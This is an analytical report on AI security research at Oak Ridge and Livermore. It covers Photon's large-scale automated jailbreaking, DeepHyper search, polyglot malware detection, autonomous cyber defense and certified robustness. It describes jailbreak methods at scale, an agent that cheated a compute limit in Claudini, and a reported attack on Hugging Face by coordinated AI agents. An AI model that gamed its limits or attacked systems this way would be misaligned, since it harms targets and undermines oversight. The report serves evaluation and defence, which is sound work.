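Suppose the surrogate predicts that attack A will succeed 40 percent of the time, with an uncertainty of 5 points, and attack B 30 percent of the time, with an uncertainty of 20 points. If κ is zero, DeepHyper tests A, which has the higher predicted success rate. This is called exploitation, using what the search has already found. If κ is 1.96, a traditional choice, A scores 49.8 and B scores 69.2, so DeepHyper tests B, which is called exploration. B will probably turn out worse than A, but it could be much better, and testing it will improve the surrogate either way.

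On a supercomputer, thousands of processors have to run this search together. Usually, one manager chooses every test and many workers run them. At large scale, the workers finish tests faster than the manager can assign new ones, so they sit idle. *Asynchronous Decentralized Bayesian Optimization for Large Scale Hyperparameter Optimization* (Egelé, Balaprakash and colleagues, 2022) removes the manager. Each worker has its own surrogate and chooses its own tests. After each test, it writes the result to shared storage and reads what the others have added, without waiting for them to finish.

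Identical workers with the same data might all choose similar tests. To prevent this, each worker draws its own starting value of κ at random, so some explore widely while others refine the best results so far. The value then falls as the worker runs more tests, shifting it toward refinement, and periodically jumps back up so that the worker explores again. This helps the search avoid getting stuck on a mediocre solution.

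Egelé and colleagues compared the two arrangements on 1,920 graphics processors (GPUs), using networks that predict how pairs of drugs affect cancer cells. Without a manager, the processors spent more than 95 percent of their time training networks, rather than less than a quarter, and the search completed 29,222 tests rather than 6,055.

ORNL says Photon uses the same arrangement. When one attack agent finds something effective, the others can immediately use the result to improve their own attacks.

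### How fast is Photon?

ORNL reports that Photon can run 60,000 jailbreak prompts an hour on Frontier and keeps 1,920 GPUs more than 95 percent busy. It does not say whether both figures come from the same run. If they do, each GPU handles about one prompt every 115 seconds. This seems slow for a chatbot, possibly because a large model can occupy several GPUs and one attack may require further models to write the prompt and judge the answer. ORNL says Frontier has 37,632 GPUs, so 1,920 is about 5 percent of the total.

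The 95 percent figure may not be a new measurement. Four years earlier, Egelé and colleagues reported "above 95%" utilization on 1,920 GPUs when tuning ordinary networks on Polaris, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. An award notice from ORNL confirms that their study used Polaris. Polaris's main queue offered at most 1,920 GPUs, but that number has no obvious significance on Frontier. The announcement of Photon also repeats the earlier paper's phrase "without loss of computational efficiency". CAISER may have repeated the experiment on Frontier at the same size, or the announcement may have attributed DeepHyper's old result to Photon. Jack Hutchins, an Oak Ridge engineer who works on robust AI, calls 95 percent utilization "very high" in the announcement but does not describe the test behind it.

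High utilization is also a weak measure of success. Egelé and colleagues warn that a search could keep it "artificially high" by choosing tests that take longer, so they also counted completed tests.

ORNL estimates that human red teams could take years to match Photon's results, but this depends on the team's pace and size. One person who wrote, submitted and recorded a prompt every five minutes for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would get through 24,000 prompts a year. At that pace, the 60,000 prompts Photon gets through in an hour would take one person two and a half years, or a team of five six months. "Years" is therefore a fair estimate for one person but not for a team of that size, although a longer run would soon produce more prompts than any team could match.

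However, few professional red teams now type every prompt. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reports that an operator at the security company Dreadnode used an AI agent to run 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model in about three hours. The table compares how long each approach would take to reach 60,000 prompts. It probably understates the agent's speed because it counts each attack as one prompt, and an attack can include several.

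| Approach | Prompts or attacks per hour | Time to reach 60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One person by hand | 12 (assumed) | 2.5 working years |
| Five people by hand | 60 (assumed) | 6 months |
| One operator with an AI agent, from Help Net Security | About 225 | About 7 working weeks |
| Photon, from ORNL | 60,000 | 1 hour |

ORNL also describes Photon's ability to run attacks in parallel as unlike any other known approach, but others already test on a comparable scale. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) tested 70 known jailbreaks on 15 language models, with about 12 million pairs of prompts and answers, which would take Photon 200 hours at its reported rate. The paper's method also balances exploration and exploitation, as it learns which jailbreak works best for each model and type of request. Parallel testing is common, though Frontier may well allow faster testing than most researchers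 can manage.

### Why speed does not measure coverage

Human experts can find a serious weakness in fewer than 60,000 attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that specialists at the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for many different requests, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI says it has since fixed the problem. Photon could run 360,000 prompts in that time, but nobody knows what they would find, so it is unclear which approach would do better.

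ORNL's announcement does not name the models that Photon attacked, how often the attacks succeeded, or what another method achieved with the same number of prompts. None of this can be worked out from the number of prompts per hour. Sixty thousand prompts might include 6,000 successes that all exploit the same flaw, or 60 successes that exploit 30 different ones. The second result would give the model's developer more to fix, despite its lower success rate.

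A simple formula shows when speed helps. If a random prompt has a probability pᵢ of triggering weakness i, the expected number of different weaknesses that a tester finds with n prompts is the sum, over all weaknesses, of

1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

At Photon's rate, a weakness that one prompt in 100 triggers will appear about 600 times in an hour of testing, and all but the first few appearances add little. A weakness that one prompt in a million triggers has a 6 percent chance of appearing in an hour and a 76 percent chance in a day. Speed therefore helps find rare weaknesses, but it cannot find a weakness that none of the prompts could trigger.

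If Photon sends only single prompts, it will miss weaknesses that appear only in longer conversations. ORNL counts Photon's work in prompts and does not mention conversations. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) covers tests of 15 commercial models, first with single prompts and then with conversations in which the attacker could keep pushing. Depending on the model, single-prompt attacks succeeded between 2.2 and 64.9 percent of the time and conversations between 7.9 and 88.3 percent, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026). The models also ranked differently in the two tests, so a model that resisted single prompts well did not necessarily do well in conversation.

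Photon's agents share their best results and concentrate on whatever works, so its prompts are not random. This should produce stronger attacks but also more repetition. Cisco describes the single-prompt failures in its own tests as "concentrated, not distributed", with a few types of attack accounting for much of the risk. A search that rewards success could spend most of its time on those few types. Exploration works against this tendency, and ORNL says that DeepHyper ensures coverage of the whole parameter space. But that space consists of attack settings, and many different settings can expose the same weakness, so a search could try a wide range of settings and still find only a few weaknesses.

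Other researchers measure variety directly. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, treat the range of risks covered by a set of attacks and the semantic diversity of those attacks as goals separate from the success rate. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) names its target, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, and reports 47 vulnerabilities, including 21 severe ones and 12 that followed previously undocumented patterns. It also compares the automated method with manual red teaming that used the same number of queries. Oak Ridge could report the same things about Photon without publishing the jailbreaks.

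The comparison with another method matters because a better search can help more than additional hardware, as it did in DeepHyper's cancer drug experiment. Egelé and colleagues also tried random search, which needs no surrogate and no coordination, and it reached an error of 0.096 on 1,920 GPUs. The guided, decentralized search reached 0.085 on only 40 GPUs and 0.079 on 1,920. However, they ran each test only once, and the task may have had little room left for improvement. If attacks on language models behave similarly, a smaller computer could find most of what Photon finds on Frontier.

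A search that only adjusts the settings of known attacks may also miss more effective ones. *Claudini* (2026) compares tuned versions of 25 published attacks with new attack algorithms designed by an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude. The agent's algorithms outperformed the tuned attacks, and the tuning method was close to Photon's. In *AutoRISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) had an agent rewrite the whole attack strategy, and raised the average success rate by 17 percentage points over the best existing method without using any GPUs of their own. Photon could adopt such methods, and a supercomputer would still be useful for testing the agent's strategies.

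Every automated search also needs a reliable way to recognize success. If a person took one minute to read each answer, checking an hour of Photon's output would take 1,000 hours, so software must do most of the judging. If the software wrongly counted 1 percent of harmless answers as successful attacks, it would report up to 600 false successes an hour, and the search would steer its agents toward more prompts of the same kind. *Claudini* reports a similar problem. Some of the agent's algorithms improved their scores by cheating, for instance by reusing the best result of an earlier run to get around a limit on computing. ORNL has not explained how Photon judges answers or how often people check its judgments.

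Photon stops searching when further attacks no longer make the model perform worse. At that point, it may have exhausted its own methods while other weaknesses remain. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI and supports continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. A fast tool would suit this approach because a laboratory could repeat its tests whenever a developer changed the model or someone published a new attack.

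ORNL also says that Photon offers "a pathway to rapid remediation", but it does not describe a developer using Photon's results to fix a model. The same kind of search can help with defense. Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, left a small language model unchanged and tuned the safeguards around it, which were standing instructions and a filter for harmful text. A laboratory could alternate the two searches, using one to find attacks and the other to adjust the safeguards, then attacking again to check whether the repair had worked.

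## What else have Oak Ridge's researchers found and argued?

Lantern and Photon attack AI models. Much of the other public research by CAISER's staff and close colleagues is about AI used as a defense, such as a malware detector or a program that protects a computer network. Some of this research predates CAISER, and many of the papers do not mention the center.

### Vaccine trials for security software

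Two years before CAISER opened, Begoli, Bridges and colleagues proposed in *What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us* (2021) that AI-based security software should go through staged trials, as vaccines do. They were writing soon after the SolarWinds attack, which reportedly affected more than 250 federal agencies and businesses. At the time, no policy required security software to reach a minimum level of effectiveness, and buyers had few independent tests to guide them.

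The proposal, which is an argument rather than an experiment, has four phases. In Phase 1, experts judge whether the design is sound and run only small tests. In Phase 2, evaluators test the software in a controlled laboratory on a larger set of harmful and harmless programs, and also attack the AI itself. In Phase 3, they test it in conditions close to a working network's, with a mix of threats that statistically matches the real one. In Phase 4, customers use the software while evaluators keep monitoring it, with the option of a recall.

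A vaccine trial needs a placebo group. Begoli and colleagues suggested using honeypots, computers that look realistic but have no defenses. Vaccine researchers calculate efficacy as

efficacy = 1 − (infection rate with vaccine ÷ infection rate with placebo)

If attackers broke into 4 of 200 protected computers (2 percent) and 40 of 200 honeypots (20 percent), the software's efficacy would be 90 percent.

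This comparison would be less clean than in medicine. A honeypot has no employee to open an infected attachment, so it may escape attacks that reach ordinary computers, and a skilled attacker may recognize it and leave. Hackers can also buy the software and practice against it, whereas a virus can't study a vaccine in advance. Begoli and colleagues accept that no trial can rule out every attack, because nobody has a complete list of possible attacks. They point out that many widely used encryption methods haven't been proven secure either, but rigorous public vetting has made them good enough for most purposes. They also expect recalls to be difficult, since customers may have long contracts and be reluctant to abandon something they have paid for.

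The idea came partly from work for the Navy. The Oak Ridge team had interviewed a few dozen security companies about their products and found that salesmanship made the discussion less clear, so it ran experiments. It tested antivirus products on 100,000 files in one experiment, and in another it launched hundreds of attack campaigns against an artificial network with email, internet access and simulated users. The team had not yet run a pilot study with honeypots.

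Begoli has continued to press for more testing. In 2024 he told reporters that he would like more regulation of it, according to GovCIO Media's *Energy Researchers Aim For Holistic Approach to AI Issues*. CAISER now evaluates AI-based defenses in ORNL's Cybersecurity Operations Research Range, which can simulate malware and activity on large networks. These evaluations roughly correspond to Phases 2 and 3.

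### Files with two identities

In an Oak Ridge test, Bridges and colleagues gave four leading commercial malware detectors 199 malicious polyglot files, each valid both as a JPG image and as a JAR file, which contains a Java program. *Where the Polyglots Are* (Koch, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) reports that none of the four products detected any of the files. A detector usually identifies a file's format first and then runs the checks for that format. These products probably classified each file as an image and never examined the program, although Koch and colleagues say they cannot prove this.

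To learn how often real attackers use the trick, they then searched public threat reports between November 2022 and January 2023. They found 15 attacks that relied on polyglots and collected 30 samples. In 2021, for example, attackers linked to North Korea's Lazarus group used a file that was both a picture and a script to gain control of victims' computers.

Thirty files are far too few to train a neural network, so Koch and colleagues wrote a program that imitates the attackers' methods by combining pairs of harmless files. It produced 1,148,604 polyglots for training and 213,109 for testing. They added 25,192 ordinary files to the training set and 9,975 to the test set. Because all the files were harmless, the network had to learn to recognize a second format rather than malicious code. Koch and colleagues adapted an existing malware detector that reads a file's raw bytes, reducing the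 number of bytes it examines at a time from 512 to 16 so it could notice a very short script inside a large file.

They measured the result, PolyConv, with the F1 score. Precision, P, is the share of flagged files that really are polyglots, and recall, R, is the share of polyglots that the detector flags. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

PolyConv scored 99.20 percent, compared with 93.32 percent for the best existing tool. But about 96 percent of the test files were polyglots, while nearly all files on a real network are ordinary. If the scores cover the whole test set, a detector that flagged every file would have a precision of 95.5 percent, a recall of 100 percent and an F1 score of 97.7 percent, higher than any of the existing tools.

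The mix of files matters even more in practice. Suppose a detector catches every polyglot and wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary files. Its precision would be 99.95 percent on this test set. On a mail server that receives a million files a day, ten of them polyglots, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day, so its precision would be 0.1 percent. Koch and colleagues chose the F1 score to penalize false alarms, but it does so only weakly when ordinary files are as scarce as they are in this test set.

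Attackers could also get around PolyConv by hiding the second file deep inside one that is too large for the network to read in full. For images, Koch and colleagues' other tool, ImSan, is a simpler defense that needs no AI. It copies the picture into a new file and discards everything else, so it does not have to detect a polyglot to make it safe. ImSan disarmed all 392 image polyglots they tested.

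### Small models, sharpened images and deepfakes

Begoli and Sadovnik have also studied whether shrinking a model makes it easier to attack. To fit a model onto a microcontroller, developers can store each weight less precisely (quantization), delete weights that matter little (pruning) or make groups of weights share one value (clustering). *The Effects of Compounded Model Size Reductions on Adversarial Robustness* (Austria, Begoli and Sadovnik, 2025) tests these techniques separately and in combination. The researchers altered both training and test data with the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, then measured the models' accuracy.

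Shrinking generally made the models less robust. Combining techniques was no worse than using one alone, which helps developers who need several to fit a model onto a chip. Some techniques seemed to help against very small changes, possibly because rounding can erase them. If a model rounds a value to the nearest 0.1, an attacker who moves it from 0.50 to 0.53 has no effect. But moving it from 0.54 to 0.56 changes the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6, so rounding can also magnify an attack. Austria and colleagues present their results as a basis for better training methods.

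Oak Ridge uses AI for geospatial work and also studies how to attack it. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI for national security* reports that the laboratory's technology has helped assess damage to buildings in Ukraine and Gaza. *Deploying Adversarial Attacks in Super-Resolution Models* (2025) describes a separate laboratory experiment that attacked models that sharpen images by predicting missing detail. The attacks worked without access to the original low-resolution images or their labels while the model was in use, so an attacker targeting satellite imagery would not have to tamper with each picture. The report recommends developing a detector for such attacks.

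Biometrics was one of CAISER's founding fields, but the public evidence consists mainly of demonstrations, such as Lantern's attack on ArcFace and the altered photograph of Begoli. The evidence on deepfakes is similar. Begoli told reporters that he and a colleague had made a video of a nonexistent person in about two hours for $10, using their merged faces and his voice. He estimated that debunking it would take months and more than $100,000, according to GovCIO Media. This comparison is anecdotal, and the gap depends on what counts as debunking. A forensic analysis might well take months, but if the video showed a real official, a record of where the official was that day might be enough.

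### Training software to defend a network

Sean Oesch, who worked on both the clinical-trials proposal and the polyglot study, is the lead author of the group's main papers on autonomous cyber defense. The aim is software that can respond to an intruder without waiting for a person, for instance by disconnecting an infected computer. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, Austria and colleagues, 2024) explains why nobody was using such software in practice. The article is mainly an argument, with two small experiments.

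The usual method is reinforcement learning. An agent observes the network, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many rounds, it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions that earn a high total reward. It may need millions of rounds, each starting from a fresh network, so researchers train it in a simulator. The agent can learn to exploit conditions that do not exist outside the simulator.

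CybORG, a widely known simulator, had such a flaw. By default, its defender always saw what the attacker did. Oesch and colleagues added more realistic odds of detection: 50 percent when the attacker creates a new user, 15 percent for a new process and 5 percent for a new session. If an attacker did each of these once and the chances were independent, the defender would miss all three about 40 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.85 × 0.95). Agents' performance varied with the odds, and Oesch and colleagues warn that a defender trained with the wrong odds may fail in a real network.

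In their other experiment, they replaced the information the agent got directly from the simulated computers with alerts like those from existing security products. This would make an agent easier to install, since most organizations already have such products. On a network with ten sections, over 100 million training steps, the agent that received alerts did better than the original. But this version had a perfect detector, which no real network has. The result shows that an agent can learn from alerts, but not how well it would cope with missed attacks and false alarms.

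A standard neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so adding computers to the defended network or giving the agent a new defensive action can mean retraining it from scratch. Researchers often test an agent in the environment where it trained, which Oesch and colleagues compare to testing an ordinary model on its training data. They recommend several specialized agents instead of one that does everything, because an agent with fewer possible actions is easier to train, test and replace.

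The group then built its own simulator, Cyberwheel, which Oesch, Chaulagain and colleagues (2024) present in *Towards a High Fidelity Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents*. Users can generate networks of different sizes and choose detectors that miss attacks or raise false alarms. In the first experiment, a proof of concept, the defender learned to set up decoy computers, and the attacker hit a decoy instead of a server.

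Each action in Cyberwheel can carry an immediate penalty and a recurring one, which shape what the defender learns. Suppose the defender loses 5 points for setting up a decoy, 1 point for each turn it runs, and 100 points for losing a server. Over 50 turns the decoy's penalties total 55 points, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of losing the server by more than 55 percentage points. If the penalty for losing the server were 1,000 points, a reduction of more than 5.5 percentage points would be enough. The group's slides list the "arbitrary reward function" among the difficulties of this kind of training. Researchers at Pacific Northwest have since used Cyberwheel to work on this problem, in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025).

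Cyberwheel also has an emulator, based on Sandia's Firewheel testbed, which runs real operating systems on virtual machines and so is closer to a working network than the simulator is. In the 2024 slides, Oesch and colleagues listed moving trained agents from the simulator to the emulator, and then to real networks, as future work. *Autonomous Cyber Defense*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, likewise treats the ability to work in an unfamiliar network as a basic requirement. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) says Cyberwheel has helped researchers compare agents, but finds that Cyberwheel's reported results still depend on particular scenarios and assumptions about detectors.

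Language models may make some of this training unnecessary. *COHORT* (2026), a paper on strengthening networks by replaying attacks, describes reinforcement-learning agents as hard to transfer. It cites an experiment in which ready-made language models attacked a simulated network at least as well as agents trained for the purpose, without any training on that network. This ability could help defenders, but attackers can also use it.

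### Agents and the cyber arms race

In *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race*, Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025) consider what happens when both sides have capable agents. Their article, written for a magazine column, presents an argument and one simulated experiment.

Oak Ridge's researchers start from the idea that skill is the scarce resource in cyber warfare. A cyber weapon tends to work well only once, because victims fix the flaw once it is known. Attackers therefore need new weapons, and as defenses improve, only states and similarly wealthy groups can afford the experts to make them. AI agents could make that expertise widely available.

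Oesch and colleagues imagine a central controller that delegates work to specialized models, one each for analyzing compiled programs, reading logs, mapping networks and finding vulnerabilities. In March 2025, they considered such a team of models imminent but thought a single agent able to replace a skilled human was probably at least a decade away. They noted that agents from the company XBOW could already find and exploit vulnerabilities in 75 percent of a set of web security tests.

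Defenders would also have agents, and in Cyberwheel, Oesch and colleagues trained an attacker with no opponent, then a defender against it, then retrained the attacker against that defender, and so on. Each side recovered after its opponent improved, but it had time to retrain while the opponent did not change, which a real attacker would not allow. The article acknowledges that defenders may be unable to adapt if agents can invent attacks in minutes or seconds. They might then resort to more aggressive measures, such as breaking into the attackers' systems. Organizations with little money would be especially exposed, because a strong defense costs more than an automated attack.

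This view is gloomier than the one in the clinical-trials proposal, which Oesch also co-wrote. In 2021, Begoli and colleagues thought it was too early to tell which side would benefit more, but saw a case for AI eventually favoring defenders if it greatly reduced the time needed to detect intruders. The later article does not measure detection times, so it does not settle that question. It does identify one advantage for defenders, who can attack the attacker's AI. In an experiment by other researchers, defenders recognized that an intruder was a language model and altered the system's responses to make it fail.

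The article then compares agents with nuclear weapons. Nuclear programs need large industrial sites, but much AI software is freely available and the computers that run it are sold commercially. Oesch and colleagues expect leading powers to keep the best systems while smaller states use "good-enough" ones to disrupt infrastructure, steal information or deter stronger rivals. Victims may not know who attacked them and could retaliate against the wrong country.

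Deterrence is the weakest part of this comparison. A state can test a nuclear weapon to show that it works and still have others to use, but if it demonstrates a cyber weapon, its rivals can repair the flaw that the weapon exploits. The article's point that cyber weapons do not last counts against the idea that small states could use them for deterrence, unless their agents can replace lost weapons quickly and everyone knows it.

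The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 supports the forecast that teams of agents would soon be able to carry out serious attacks. It also suggests that a single agent will match a skilled human's abilities sooner than the forecast of a decade, although an attack by hundreds of agents doesn't test that directly. The agents organized themselves through a shared message board, without a central controller. No state or criminal directed them, whereas the article assumes that agents serve people who want to attack. The incident provides less support for the claim about small states, because the agents belonged to a leading AI company.

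In a related article, *Living Off the LLM*, Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025) use a small demonstration to argue that intruders could misuse language models that organizations run on their own computers. They conclude that a model's trained refusals are a security feature as well as an ethical safeguard.

### Experiments, tools and opinion

The table classifies these works and adds the paper on Lantern.

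| Subject | Source | Kind of work | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials for security AI | Begoli and colleagues, 2021 | Argument | No new test |
| Polyglot files | Koch and colleagues, 2024 | Experiment, with two tools | Imitations of attackers' files |
| Autonomous defense | Oesch and colleagues, 2024 | Argument, with two experiments | Simulated networks |
| Cyberwheel | Oesch and colleagues, 2024 | System | Simulated networks |
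| Cyber arms race | Oesch and colleagues, 2025 | Argument, with one experiment | Simulated networks |
| Misuse of local language models | Oesch and colleagues, 2025 | Argument, with a demonstration | One family of small open models |
| Shrunken models | Austria and colleagues, 2025 | Experiment | Models under two standard attacks |
| Image sharpening | *Deploying Adversarial Attacks in Super-Resolution Models*, 2025 | Experiment | Super-resolution models |
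| Lantern | Young and colleagues, 2025 | System | Individual images |

Four of the nine papers present arguments, three report experiments and two describe systems. The total is approximate because papers seldom carry the center's name. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense*, for instance, mentions CAISER in Sadovnik's biography but credits a different Oak Ridge initiative for the work.

Three of the four arguments include some testing, but most of the evidence comes from simulations or from data the researchers made themselves. The main exception is the earlier testing of commercial security products, in which Oak Ridge found a failure that customers could act on.

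The largest gap in the public work is on language models, where there is little measurement of how often particular models fail. Sadovnik leads projects on their vulnerabilities, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and Photon can attack them in bulk. Agencies that commission such tests may receive detailed results. A laboratory has good reason not to publish working attacks, but it could publish failure rates without them.

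## What does Lawrence Livermore study about safe and trustworthy AI?

Most of the public research on AI security at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) comes from a small group of computer scientists around Bhavya Kailkhura. The group first looked for mathematical proof that image classifiers would resist attack, and now works mainly on language models. In 2026 LLNL and the Energy Department also launched two testbeds where electric utilities and other energy organizations can examine AI models before relying on them. LLNL does not appear to have a dedicated center for AI security.

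### A research area instead of a center

LLNL coordinates its AI work through its Data Science Institute and its AI Innovation Incubator. Its main web page on AI mentions no unit for AI security, but the institute has a subject area called "Safe and Responsible AI". Bhavya Kailkhura leads it, according to LLNL's *Shaping the future of responsible AI for national security and scientific discovery*, and he also works in the Center for Applied Scientific Computing, a research division. His interest in unreliable data goes back to his doctoral thesis, *Distributed Inference and Learning with Adversarial Data*, completed in 2016. His LLNL page, *Bhavya Kailkhura*, lists "ML safety and alignment" and adversarial robustness among his research interests.

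Livermore's work on safe and trustworthy AI is organized as a subject area, which is looser than a center. Kailkhura often writes with two Livermore colleagues, Brian Bartoldson and James Diffenderfer, and with university researchers, who lead much of the joint work. The same few names recur, so outsiders can follow the group's papers more easily than CAISER's. But LLNL does not appear to have published a staff count or budget for AI safety. *Research Overview*, from CARE, a University of Illinois center for safe and responsible AI, lists Livermore as a partner in research on AI safety in science.

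Livermore also does some of the outreach that Oak Ridge assigned to CAISER. Livermore hosted a workshop on AI safety for national laboratories, universities and companies. Brian Giera, who directs the Data Science Institute, contributed to a primer on AI for state lawmakers and helped present it to them, according to the Livermore Lab Foundation.

LLNL describes many of its uses of AI as "high regret", because a faulty decision could endanger people or cost a great deal. Kailkhura divides the risks into intentional ones, in which adversaries attack a system or poison its data, and unintentional ones, in which users misunderstand how it works or where it is likely to fail. The second category is close to unreliability, but he attributes part of the problem to users' expectations. It doesn't obviously include misalignment, although he has warned that AI failures could take unfamiliar forms.

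### What a certificate of robustness guarantees

A Livermore project tried to prove that attacks on a model could not succeed. Oak Ridge's later tools, Lantern and Photon, search for attacks that work, so a better attack may still exist if they find none. Kailkhura's *Safe and Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes two lines of work in the Livermore project: certification, which checks the robustness of a finished model, and "assured design", which trains a model to be provably robust. The project's papers date from 2020 to 2022. Kailkhura suggested using the results in automated threat recognition, asteroid detection and the protection of critical infrastructure.

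A certificate is a statement about one input, x, and one limit, ε. It guarantees that

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ no larger than ε

where f(x) is the label that the model gives to x. The guarantee covers every change within the limit, including those that nobody has thought of trying.

The calculation is short for a linear classifier. In the earlier evasion example, the weights were 2, −1 and 0.5, so an attacker could lower the score by at most 3.5ε. An image that scores 0.3 therefore keeps its label if ε is below 0.3 ÷ 3.5, or about 0.086. The attack in that example succeeded because its ε was 0.1.

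Deep networks have no such formula. One approach is to calculate the range of values that each artificial neuron could take if the input changed within the limit, then pass those ranges on to the next layer. The method certifies the input if the correct label still has the highest score in the worst case. However, the ranges tend to grow too wide. Suppose an input number can vary between 0.4 and 0.6, and two neurons each copy it. The network then subtracts the second copy from the first and adds 0.1. The result is always 0.1 because the copies are identical, but a method that tracks only the ranges has to allow for 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.1, or −0.1. If a score below zero changes the label, the method won't certify the input, even though no attack within the limit could change its label.

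This error is on the cautious side, since a sound method never certifies an unsafe input. Researchers can reduce it by recording how each neuron depends on the input, so that the two copies cancel out. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, a 2020 paper from the project, automates the calculation of such bounds for many types of network.

Another method, randomized smoothing, treats the network as a black box. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a vote. If a share p of the copies, more than half, gets the winning label, no change smaller than

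R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts p into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With a σ of 0.25 and 90 percent of the vote, R is 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32. This is an L2 distance, which an attacker could spend entirely on one number or spread over the whole image. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so spreading the change evenly allows only 0.32 ÷ √3,072, or about 0.006, for each. Because the method has to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, the certificate also carries a small chance of error.

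A certificate doesn't show that the label is right. A model that labeled every picture a tank would get a certificate for every picture, at any distance. A certificate also covers only the kind of change that the distance measures. Rotating the camera slightly changes most of an image's pixel values, often by more than ε, although a person would barely notice the difference.

An ordinary certificate also does not protect against poisoned training data. Kailkhura and colleagues examined this weakness in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2021). In *COPA*, they extended certification to cover poisoned data for agents that learn from recorded experience.

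Kailkhura writes in his summary that the project "paved the path" to models that are "foolproof to intentional perturbations", which is a stronger claim than any certificate supports. The project also covered natural corruption, such as noise in an image, so it addressed ordinary unreliability as well as attacks.

### Why a toy problem remains unsolved

Certified methods usually protect against smaller changes than an attacker might make, so much research instead measures how a model performs against the strongest known attacks. The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. The attacker may change each color value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, or about 3 percent. The best classifiers are nearly 100 percent accurate on the original pictures, but in 2024, after a decade of effort, they barely exceeded 70 percent under attack.

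Four Livermore researchers, including Bartoldson and Diffenderfer, suspected that existing models might have limited adversarial robustness because they were too small or had too little data. They trained hundreds of models to test this in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024).

The main defense is adversarial training. Its goal is to find the weights θ that minimize

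average over the training images of [ max over allowed δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

where y is the correct label and L is the loss. An attack looks for the change that makes the loss as large as possible, and the developer then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. The training attack in this study took ten steps for each image, which makes each round of training about nine times as expensive as normal.

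Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million pictures. The collection of real pictures is far too small for this, so they used image generators to make artificial ones. They measured the quality of the artificial pictures by FID, a score that is lower when the pictures as a group look more like real ones. The scores for their seven sets ranged from 35.54, which is poor, to 1.65.

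They then looked for a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from the resources used to train it. Their central version was

L = A ÷ N^α + B′ ÷ D^β + E′

N is the number of weights and D the number of training pictures. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grows. If α were 0.5, for instance, a network four times as large would have half the first term. E′ is the loss that remains with an infinitely large network and infinite data. Two of the quantities depend on the quality of the pictures:

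B′ = B·(1 + FID)^ζ and E′ = E·(1 + FID)^ε

In this formula, ε is a fitted exponent, not the size of an attack. If the pictures are perfect, the FID is zero, B′ equals B and E′ equals E.

The researchers first estimated the formula's main constants from 40 training runs on their best pictures, one for each combination of eight networks and five amounts of data. They then held those constants fixed and estimated ζ and ε from three lower-quality sets of pictures. The finished formula accurately predicted the loss on two other sets that were not used in the fitting.

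They also tried two other approaches. In one, they drew a curve through the lowest loss any model had reached at each level of computing. In the other, they used a more complicated formula in which poor pictures limit the benefit of adding more, which let them include the worst set. All three approaches led to similar conclusions.

The formula also shows how to divide computing between network size and training data. With good data, the two should grow at roughly the same rate. With 100 times as much computing, for example, a developer should make the network about 9 times as large and use about 11 times as many pictures. The previous record holder had 267 million weights, too many for the amount of computing used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount to train a network of 79 million weights, which got 71.59 percent of attacked pictures right, about one percentage point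 more. Their largest training run, which used 500 million pictures, reached a record 73.71 percent.

However, the formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90 percent. Even with unlimited perfect data, a model would need about 10³⁰ calculations to get close to that level, which would take 25,000 top graphics processors about 3,000 years. That is hundreds of millions of times the computing used for the record model.

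This ceiling could result from a flaw in the formula. The researchers could observe only the beginning of the curve, and extrapolating so far could turn a small error into a large one. They therefore looked at the attacked pictures that had fooled their best model, 2,629 of the 10,000 in the test. Three team members and OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to label them.

The people labeled about 64 percent of these pictures correctly, and each person did at least 21 percent worse than on the unaltered versions. Some pictures no longer showed anything recognizable. Others clearly showed the wrong thing, and people no longer saw a horse in one altered picture of a horse. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the pictures "invalid", meaning that the original label no longer fit. In 39 percent of those, the model and most of the people made the same mistake.

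Assuming people would correctly label every picture the model got right, they would score an estimated 90.46 percent on the whole test, almost exactly the predicted ceiling. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the estimate for people to 96.46 percent and the model's score to 79.49 percent. That leaves a gap of about 17 percentage points, so invalid pictures explain only part of the model's weakness.

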